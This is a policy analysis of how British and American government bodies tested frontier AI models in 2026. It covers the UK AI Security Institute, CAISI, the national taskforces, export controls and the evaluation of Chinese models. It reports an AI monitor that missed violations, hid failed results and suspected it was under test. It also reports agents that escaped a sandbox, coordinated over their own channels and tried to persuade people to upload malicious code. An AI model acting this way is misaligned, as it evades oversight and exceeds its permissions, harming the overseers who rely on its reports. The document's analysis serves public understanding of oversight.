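A typical evaluation starts when a company gives the institute's testers access to a model, which often stays on the company's computers. The testers choose tasks that would show a dangerous ability. For hacking, a task might be to break into a practice computer network and find a hidden piece of text. They connect the model to the software tools a hacker would use and let it work inside an isolated environment called a sandbox.

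The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times. They then read the transcripts, because a model that failed might have lacked the ability, refused to help, misunderstood the instructions or run into a fault in the test. The testers tell the company what they found, which may give it time to fix a weakness before release, and the institute publishes some of the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that pre-release testing has identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

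A model that breaks into the practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a more skilful tester and better tools. The institute therefore has good reason to keep improving its tests even when a model appears harmless.

In May 2026 the institute published a measurement of how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. Testers can rate tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, then find the longest tasks a model can reliably complete. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, if the best models could manage one-hour tasks, their successors a year later could manage tasks of about five hours. The newest models had improved substantially faster than that.

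The trend is more useful to ministers than a single score because it suggests how long they have to prepare. But it doesn't translate directly into successful attacks on real networks, where staff may be watching for intruders and owners may have fixed the weaknesses that a practice network leaves open.

A later evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, dealt with a different problem. Developers increasingly rely on AI to check the work of other AI, because people cannot read everything that large numbers of AI agents produce. AI agents are models that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports the institute's main results:

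- Astra missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed.
- The figure rose to 51 per cent when it could also read the model's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out as it reasons.
- Astra suspected that it was in a test in 85 per cent of runs.

It also hid failed results from reviewers. The increase from 19 to 51 per cent is surprising because extra information should help a reviewer. Astra may have accepted excuses in the written reasoning, but the percentages alone cannot establish the cause. A company could not make this kind of checking safe simply by giving the AI reviewer more to read.

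The 85 per cent figure casts some doubt on the other two, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The true rate of bad behaviour could therefore be higher. Jones never faced skilled deception, but AISI has to allow for it from the models it tests.

### The loss of access in June 2026

In June 2026 the institute lost access to models because of American export controls. That November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute's way of working had "been under threat".

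The loss exposed a weakness in relying on companies' goodwill, because a company may be willing to share a model but still need its own government's permission. By 12 October AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that these tests followed work with "leading AI developers and the US Government".

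A British law requiring access might not have helped much in June. It could have stopped a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it couldn't have authorised an American company to break American export rules.

### An AI Taskforce at the centre of government

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and announced a new AI Taskforce on the 24th. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) again cites the Vaccine Taskforce, this time as proof of what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can do. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, chairs the new taskforce. The announcement credits him with leading the Vaccine Taskforce. Vallance had pressed for its creation, but Bingham chaired it.

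Accountability for the Taskforce is not especially clear. Vallance reports to Burnham, while the Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan. The announcement also says that Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, will lead the Taskforce. In August the government appointed Oliver Ilott as director general to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Vallance also chairs a programme for economic growth between Oxford and Cambridge. A chair, a minister and a senior official can work well together, but if the Taskforce fails, it may be hard to say which of them was responsible.

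The AI Taskforce's purpose is also much broader than buying vaccines. It directs the government's whole AI strategy and has to spread the use of AI through public services and encourage growth. This job has no clear end point, and it is hard to tell whether the Taskforce or something else produced the growth. The AI Taskforce lacks the single goal with an obvious test of success that probably helped the Vaccine Taskforce most.

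The announcement's only sentence on AISI moved responsibility for it to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This new office combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office and also houses the Taskforce, but the announcement does not say that Vallance or Ilott is in charge of AISI.

The move brings AISI's evidence closer to the prime minister, but it also puts the people who warn about AI in the same office as those whose job is to increase its use. The American armed services had reason after 1952 to exaggerate foreign weapons, whereas officials promoting AI might prefer to hear that the risks are small. Keeping the institute separate from the Taskforce gives it some protection from their influence.

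The same reorganisation abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI since 2023. Science went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and AI policy is now shared between that department and the Cabinet Office. The Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Oli Tao* describes Tao, one of Narayan's private secretaries, as working across both. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to question officials about AI safety in October, and its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed AISI's director, the head of the Cabinet Office and a director general from the business department.

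On 30 November the footer of the institute's own website still placed it in the old science department.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

For a year AISI also had a link to the prime minister through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung. She became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and kept her job at the institute. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

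Because Leung held both roles, she knew how the institute had reached its results and could explain to the prime minister which ones were solid. Jones had relied on Lindemann for that. But Leung was advising the prime minister on AI risk while serving as a senior manager of the organisation that measured it, so she could hardly give him a detached opinion of AISI's work.

At the end of September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She combined these roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

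Her two roles are now the most visible connection between AISI and the Taskforce. This is a sensible way to keep her knowledge, but the connection depends on one person. The institute has also changed directors often. Ilott left in 2025 to become the science department's interim director general for AI, with AISI among his responsibilities. Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director, and Henry de Zoete was running the institute by September 2026. But Ilott's move to the Taskforce means its senior official knows the institute well.

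### When AI agents did more than their operators intended

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks. Narayan described the incidents in his September statement to Parliament. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents set up their own communication channels and coordinated over several days. Some agents tried to persuade real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code.

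All the incidents took place during testing or development, under conditions that Narayan said differed from ordinary use. Some testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models kept acting as if they were in a simulation after they had reached the real internet. He thought good security practice and full monitoring would almost certainly have prevented every incident.

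This is reassuring only if developers follow good practice, and the institute's own incident shows that even specialists may not. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. After detecting the problem, it stopped all related activity and investigated. To its credit, it published the results; otherwise it would have been difficult to ask companies for openness. It then began to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they ran and strengthen its sandboxes, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security.

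Narayan also announced £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes. One deals with AI and biological threats, and the other is building a government team to respond when agents cause an incident.

On 12 October the government set out further measures. The NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Officials would also look at ways to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The government would consider adding protection against loss of control to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

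Near-miss reporting is probably the most valuable of these ideas. The summer's incidents came to light because the organisations involved reported them, and a company that wanted to hide such an incident might have been able to do so. But most of the October package consisted of promises to examine or consider something. The part already producing results was a pair of pilot projects that used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems. These projects were countermeasures in the old sense, and they relied on the same abilities that make the models dangerous.

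### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is a four-page warning from AISI's two directors, dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham read from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The government published the full letter that afternoon at his request.

The directors' main concern was the use of AI to develop better AI. If models take over more of that work, progress could speed up while people understand less of it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Faisal cites two of the figures behind the warning. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development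 work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

Both figures came from the companies. AISI can test a model it has access to, but it can't easily see how a company organises its own research, so it depends on the companies' goodwill for this evidence too.

De Zoete and Burnikell added that nobody has a method that ensures a model will always act as its developers intend. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and prefaced this with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". This is good practice in an assessment because it tells the reader clearly what the writers concluded and how sure they are.

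The letter reached the prime minister without passing through any intermediate office, but the public heard a more confident version of it that same day. Burnham read out its statement of uncertainty in full, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Between his two quotations from the letter, he added in his own words that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), then attributed those words to the institute. No 10's news story quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

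Burnham had other reasons for his announcement besides the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and he told MPs that people in the industry had been asking for governments to step in. He had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The letter gave him independent scientific support for something he was already preparing to say.

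### What Burnham did next

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He also proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, built around four principles that he called guardrails:

1. People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
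4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third principle would change AISI's position most. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, which would let them see how a company uses AI in its own research. The fourth principle is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, because a developer cannot choose who uses a model that anyone can download.

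AISI was also to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Burnham offered AISI's help to other countries. He asked companies to be open and to accept independent testing, but did not announce a law requiring either.

Burnham also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, after an attack that had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though the investigation was continuing. He told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection or reporting could explain some of that rise, but an increase that large would still be a good reason to check the defences.

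The response was quick compared with earlier cases. Churchill's government took about six weeks to act on the MAUD report. But it approved a programme to build something, whereas Burnham's most important proposal needs other countries to agree. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

### Whether goodwill is enough

Less than two weeks before the letter, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but finds ten gaps in the British system that limit what the institute can do. These include the lack of a legal right to examine models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a release.

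Voluntary testing works well when the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company agree about a model's danger, but that is also when a legal power is least necessary. Suppose AISI's testers conclude that a new model would give a terrorist serious help with a biological weapon, and the company disagrees. The testers can explain their evidence to the company and warn ministers, who can telephone the chief executive and, if necessary, criticise the company in public. AISI has no power to stop the company releasing the model.

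The reply is that trust gets the institute things that a legal right might not. A company facing a regulator has reason to provide only what the law requires. A company that has invited the testers in may show them an unfinished model, switch off the safeguards so they can see how it behaves without them, and let its engineers answer questions. The company also benefits by learning about weaknesses its own staff have missed. The committee accepts that cooperation made AISI's work possible and wants to protect it.

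This is a strong argument for keeping cooperation, but it doesn't show that cooperation would collapse if the law also set a minimum. Banks talk frankly to their supervisors even though the supervisors can punish them. Relying on trust also carries a risk, because an institute that needs access to next year's models has a reason to be lenient about this year's. AISI's unflattering results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that it has not been lenient, at least in that case.

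The government's position has changed. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give AISI binding powers. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Her written answer, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists data protection and equality law among the rules that already apply. That approach suits a chatbot in a hospital, but it would not have covered the incidents of summer 2026, when agents escaped during testing, before they had customers or any ordinary use to regulate.

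In September 2026 the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan, in its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the OpenAI escape. In October Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". He also asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but this request was not binding.

In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry and waited almost two months for a reply. In his letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne told de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The delay may have been due only to poor administration during a reorganisation. But Parliament needs to be able to question a body that asks companies for openness and has no statute defining its duties.

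### Links with the intelligence agencies

AISI's closest public connection with intelligence is through the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI and the NCSC are preparing the response to incidents involving AI agents, and AISI is supplying evidence for the government's cyber security rules. When AISI changed its name in 2025, the government said the institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider national security community, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

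People have also moved between the organisations. Beaumont, the interim director, was previously GCHQ's head of AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

The institute also has a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took this as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that the models' security flaws could endanger national security. The criticism concerns the military's possible uses of AI more than AISI's testing, but a body that helps the military adopt a model may find it harder to report that the model is unsafe.

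These connections matter because AISI's testers can examine models that companies share or publish, but not those that a foreign government or laboratory keeps secret. Finding out about secret models is a job for the intelligence agencies. In Jones's terms, AISI both collects and collates, but from a narrow range of sources, most of which have chosen to cooperate.

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) would be an obvious place to combine test results with secret intelligence on what China and other states are building. It already works from the Cabinet Office, so the institute's move in 2026 brought the two bodies closer together. But the announcement of that move does not mention the JIC, and the November warning reached Burnham as a letter from AISI's directors rather than as a JIC assessment. A letter is quicker and makes clear whose judgement it is, but a JIC assessment could have drawn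 on both kinds of evidence.

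## The American AI testing centre and the task force led by the intelligence chief

The American government divides the job of judging AI among several bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are so good at hacking that they need special handling. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the intelligence agencies, is responsible for finding out what other countries are building. In October 2026 President Trump also put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, which has until February 2027 to report on the risks and what the government should do about them.

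### How Trump replaced the 2024 plan

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that set out who should test AI models and for what. It made the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) the main contact for AI companies and put it in charge of unclassified tests, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The NSA had to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The Energy Department, which maintains American nuclear weapons, led the testing for nuclear risks. Companies took part voluntarily.

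Biden also wanted one office to collate the results. Any agency that ran or paid for a safety test had 30 days to share them with the institute, which had to report to the president at least once a year. The first report was not due until July 2025, six months after Trump took office. By then his administration had renamed the institute and changed its priorities.

In June 2026 Trump replaced the plan with two documents. The first, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is an executive order of 2 June, mainly about hacking. The NSA director uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A company can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order says the scheme doesn't authorise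 compulsory licensing.

The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June and formally rescinded Biden's memorandum. It is mostly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. It gave the NSA and the DNI 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI for national security work.

| Task | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's two documents, June 2026 |
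|---|---|---|
| Testing hacking ability | AI Safety Institute (unclassified) and NSA (classified) | NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Testing nuclear risks | Energy Department | No agency named |
| Testing biological and chemical risks | AI Safety Institute, with other departments planning classified tests | No agency named |
| Collating all the results | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

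The Commerce Department lost the most. Under the June order, the other departments only have to consult it, through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trump did not address the memorandum to Commerce.

The NSA is a sensible choice to assess hacking because it knows far more than a standards agency about how states break into computer networks. But the published documents do not make anyone responsible for combining its results with evidence about biological weapons or models that escape human control. A classified annex to the memorandum, due in September, may have filled some of these gaps.

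### What CAISI does

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. He kept it as AI companies' main government contact for testing commercial AI. The Trump administration also wanted it to study foreign models, and in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to research whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views and to publish the results where appropriate.

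Like Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI depends on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

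Companies often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is useful because a question can itself reveal a secret. A nuclear weapons expert testing whether a model can solve a particular design problem cannot type that problem into a company's ordinary computers. Specialists from across government can join CAISI's evaluations, and they advise it through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The group gives a small centre access to expertise it could not afford to hire, though its members still work for their own agencies.

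### Testing a Chinese model

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI 2026). Because the weights were public, CAISI could run its own copy on rented computers without asking DeepSeek. To check its setup, it repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result. Evidence this good is rare in scientific intelligence. In 1942 British forces had to make a parachute raid to bring back parts of one German radar.

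CAISI used nine sets of tasks covering five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed itself to the overall set beforehand, so it could not drop tests because it disliked the results. Six of the nine show the pattern:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
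| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To turn these percentages into a single score, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model completes the task is

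p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, counting each of the five subjects equally. It puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 13 times better. If V4 Pro has an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93 per cent of the time.

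Finally, CAISI converted the score into a time lag. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

The table helps explain why the two estimates differ. V4 Pro came close to the American models on well-known public tests, and it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in mathematics. It did much worse on the two private tests and the hacking puzzles, none of which DeepSeek had reported. A developer can choose to publish its best results, and questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data. The private tests are therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek's figures overstated its model's abilities.

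The eight-month figure is less certain than the finding that V4 Pro was behind. It depends on the choice of subjects and on giving them equal weight, so a set with more mathematics would have produced a smaller gap. CAISI also compared only released models, and both Chinese and American companies could have better unreleased ones.

V4 Pro was also fairly cheap to run, costing less than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Cost matters for security as well as business, because someone with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model.

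### How far behind the Chinese models were

That summer two more Chinese models appeared within a month of each other. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July. Overall, it was about as capable as an American model from six months earlier, but in hacking its nearest equivalent was only four months old, a difference that a single figure for the Chinese lag would not have shown.

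Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had overtaken it in the text ranking of Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The article said America's eight-month lead might have collapsed.

A week after the release, however, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test in which the testers asked K3 to write programs that exploited 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. In the worst case, such an attack lets the attacker run any code they like on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

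They also let K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

Axios and the testers could both be right, because people's preferences between answers don't measure hacking ability. The test results are also preliminary. K3's overall cyber score was based only on the 41 browser flaws, and the simulated network had no defenders and contained a route its designers had deliberately included.

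However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This is worrying even if K3 is well behind the American models. The size of the gap matters to competing governments, but the owner of a badly protected network has more reason to care about what a freely available model can do.

A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

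### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The administration removed the first, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while still running NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

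CAISI also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The same report says CAISI has stopped publishing its research. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

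In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, complained about missing results. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments, and asked why its latest work on Chinese models left out censorship. Khanna belongs to the opposition and relied largely on the press, but CAISI's publications partly support him. In November 2025 CAISI measured how closely Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages, while its evaluation of V4 Pro the following spring included no such measurement.

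Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's managers to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

Britain also moved its testers closer to the head of government in 2026, but it announced the move, and MPs could call the responsible officials to explain it. An informal arrangement offers much less protection, because if a report never appears, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's acting head, the commerce secretary or somebody in the White House decided to withhold it.

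### What the intelligence agencies do about foreign AI

The intelligence agencies have to find out about the foreign models that CAISI cannot obtain. In a memorandum of June 2026, Trump told the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. This covers models, chips and data centres, and what foreign governments plan to do with them. The State Department has to work out how to share the findings with allies.

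Collection is still divided by source, as in Jones's day. The CIA recruits agents, the NSA intercepts communications, and other agencies take satellite photographs. Each large agency has its own analysts, and the DNI's office produces the assessments they agree on. Very little of this reaches the public. The office's threat assessment of March 2025 judged that China had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, but readers cannot tell from that how good China's unreleased models are.

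American analysts do have one big advantage, since their own country has already built the technology. Suppose an agent reports that a Chinese laboratory has finished training a new model, and satellite photographs show that its data centre has doubled in size. CAISI knows how well the laboratory's previous model performed, and American engineers know roughly how much models improve with more computing power. Together they could estimate what the new model can do before anyone outside China has used it.

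Such an estimate could still be badly wrong if the laboratory had found a better training method, just as American estimates of the Soviet bomb went wrong by assuming a shortage of uranium. Someone would also have to combine the test results with the secret reports. The TRAINS Taskforce could do some of this because its members have access to classified work, but its stated subject is the national security testing of models, which is narrower than judging a foreign programme.

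The memorandum also called for the agencies to help American companies protect their models. One danger is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies can warn companies about likely attackers, help vet staff and take part in practice attacks. If companies share details of real attacks in return, the agencies also gain intelligence on foreign laboratories.

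### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the American government also put compulsory export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict who outside a country may receive a technology, so they could apply even though Trump's order of the same month had left testing voluntary.

The Kimi K3 results are the best argument for controls of this kind. In July the leading American models could carry out attacks that the best downloadable Chinese model could not, so keeping hostile users away from the American models had some value. That value falls as open-weight models improve, because anyone can download them.

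The controls also affected friendly governments, and AISI lost access to American models for a time. The two countries' testers published their joint study of Kimi K3 in July, so their cooperation on Chinese models survived the dispute. But controls that block an ally's testers along with an opponent's hackers remove one of the few independent checks on a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

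Trump announced his AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It is supposed to coordinate the whole federal effort on AI, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term. He had been director of national intelligence for less than three months when Trump made him chair. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks among the members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (ABC News, 2026) also lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the head of the government's personnel office, Scott Kupor.

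The role of Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is less clear. Ruberry describes Ferguson and Clayton as heading the task force together, whereas ABC News names Clayton as leader and Ferguson as a member. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, and can take companies to court for deceiving the public.

Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is concentrating on ways to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's powers could therefore matter a good deal. If a company publicly promises to test its models and then doesn't, the FTC might be able to treat the broken promise as deception. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that had promised nothing.

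The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its report. That makes the report due around 12 February 2027. It has to describe AI's risks and opportunities and decide what the federal government is responsible for. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, adds that the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate study of three subjects:

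- cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of models and accountability for what they do

This list is broader than the hacking tests in the June order and covers at least two of the dangers that Trump's June documents did not assign to anyone. But the council can only advise, so its study will not give any agency the job of testing for those dangers.

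### The companies' December deadlines

Five days before he announced the task force, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing", but as of early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing it.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

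An outside auditor could see things that CAISI normally can't, such as whether a company watches the AI agents that work on its own research. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before anyone has to say what standards apply. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the firm they inspect pays them, but they work under legal standards and regulators can punish them for bad work. Clayton knows that system well from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI auditor under a voluntary accord would risk less by approving poor controls.

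### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Banks, telephones and governments depend on a small number of these methods. A weakness may let an attacker read a message or forge a signature with far less computing than the designers thought necessary.

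In Jones's time, intelligence officers had to look for dangerous new capabilities in other countries. In this case, two private companies found one in their own laboratories and chose to tell the American government, whose agencies had not collected the information themselves.

The findings were harder to judge outside government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The NSA was well placed to check this because it employs many cryptographers. It also had an interest in the answer, because it protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A weakness that endangers American banks might also help the NSA read another government's messages, and the agency would lose that use if everybody replaced the faulty method.

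In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and that it wanted any further research done by a small team working in coordination with the agency. The two companies published a joint statement on 5 December that did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

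| | The NSA's reported request | The companies' joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Further research | Pause it, and limit later work to a small team coordinating with the NSA | No pause announced |
| The existing findings | Not covered in the report of the request | Access restricted |
| Public use of the models | Not covered in the report of the request | New safeguards against developing attacks |

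The two accounts can both be true. The only source for the request is a newspaper report of private discussions, and the companies may have agreed to part of it without saying so. But they had no evident legal duty to stop, and the public statement seems to describe their own precautions more than it accepts the NSA's terms.

Secrecy would be useful if it gave people time to replace the weak methods before an attacker found the same flaws. Replacing a method takes longer than fixing an ordinary software fault, because the same method may be built into millions of devices made by different companies. Secrecy is much less useful if others are likely to make the same discovery soon. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody could assume such findings would stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so the companies should disclose them carefully but not slow the research.

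Once Jones learned that the Germans knew about Window, the radar-jamming foil, he decided there was no longer any reason to keep it secret. Intelligence on foreign cryptography research could help settle the present argument in the same way, and the DNI is the official best placed to ask for it.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, sets the standards for civilian encryption and wants weak methods replaced, which puts its interests at odds with those of the NSA's codebreakers. If the NSA alone decides how long a finding about a faulty method stays secret, nobody involved in the decision mainly represents the people who rely on that method.

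### Whether an intelligence chief should be in charge

The best reason to put Clayton in charge is that he can see secret evidence about foreign models. He can compare it with CAISI's test results and tell the president whether an American precaution would give a rival an advantage. A science adviser without that access would have to trust the agencies' account of the evidence.

Clayton also has more authority than an ordinary committee chairman. He can set priorities for collection, so he can request missing information instead of waiting for an agency to offer it. The task force includes the heads of several departments that would have to carry out its decisions, and it answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. Jones never had such formal standing during the war. Gold reports that people in Washington have been mostly positive about Clayton's work as chair.

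But a DNI has less authority than the title suggests. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and the CIA has its own director. The June order gives the decision about dangerous models to the director of the NSA, who does not have to consult the DNI. Clayton needs the defence secretary's cooperation to change how the NSA does this work, which is one good reason to have the secretary on the task force.

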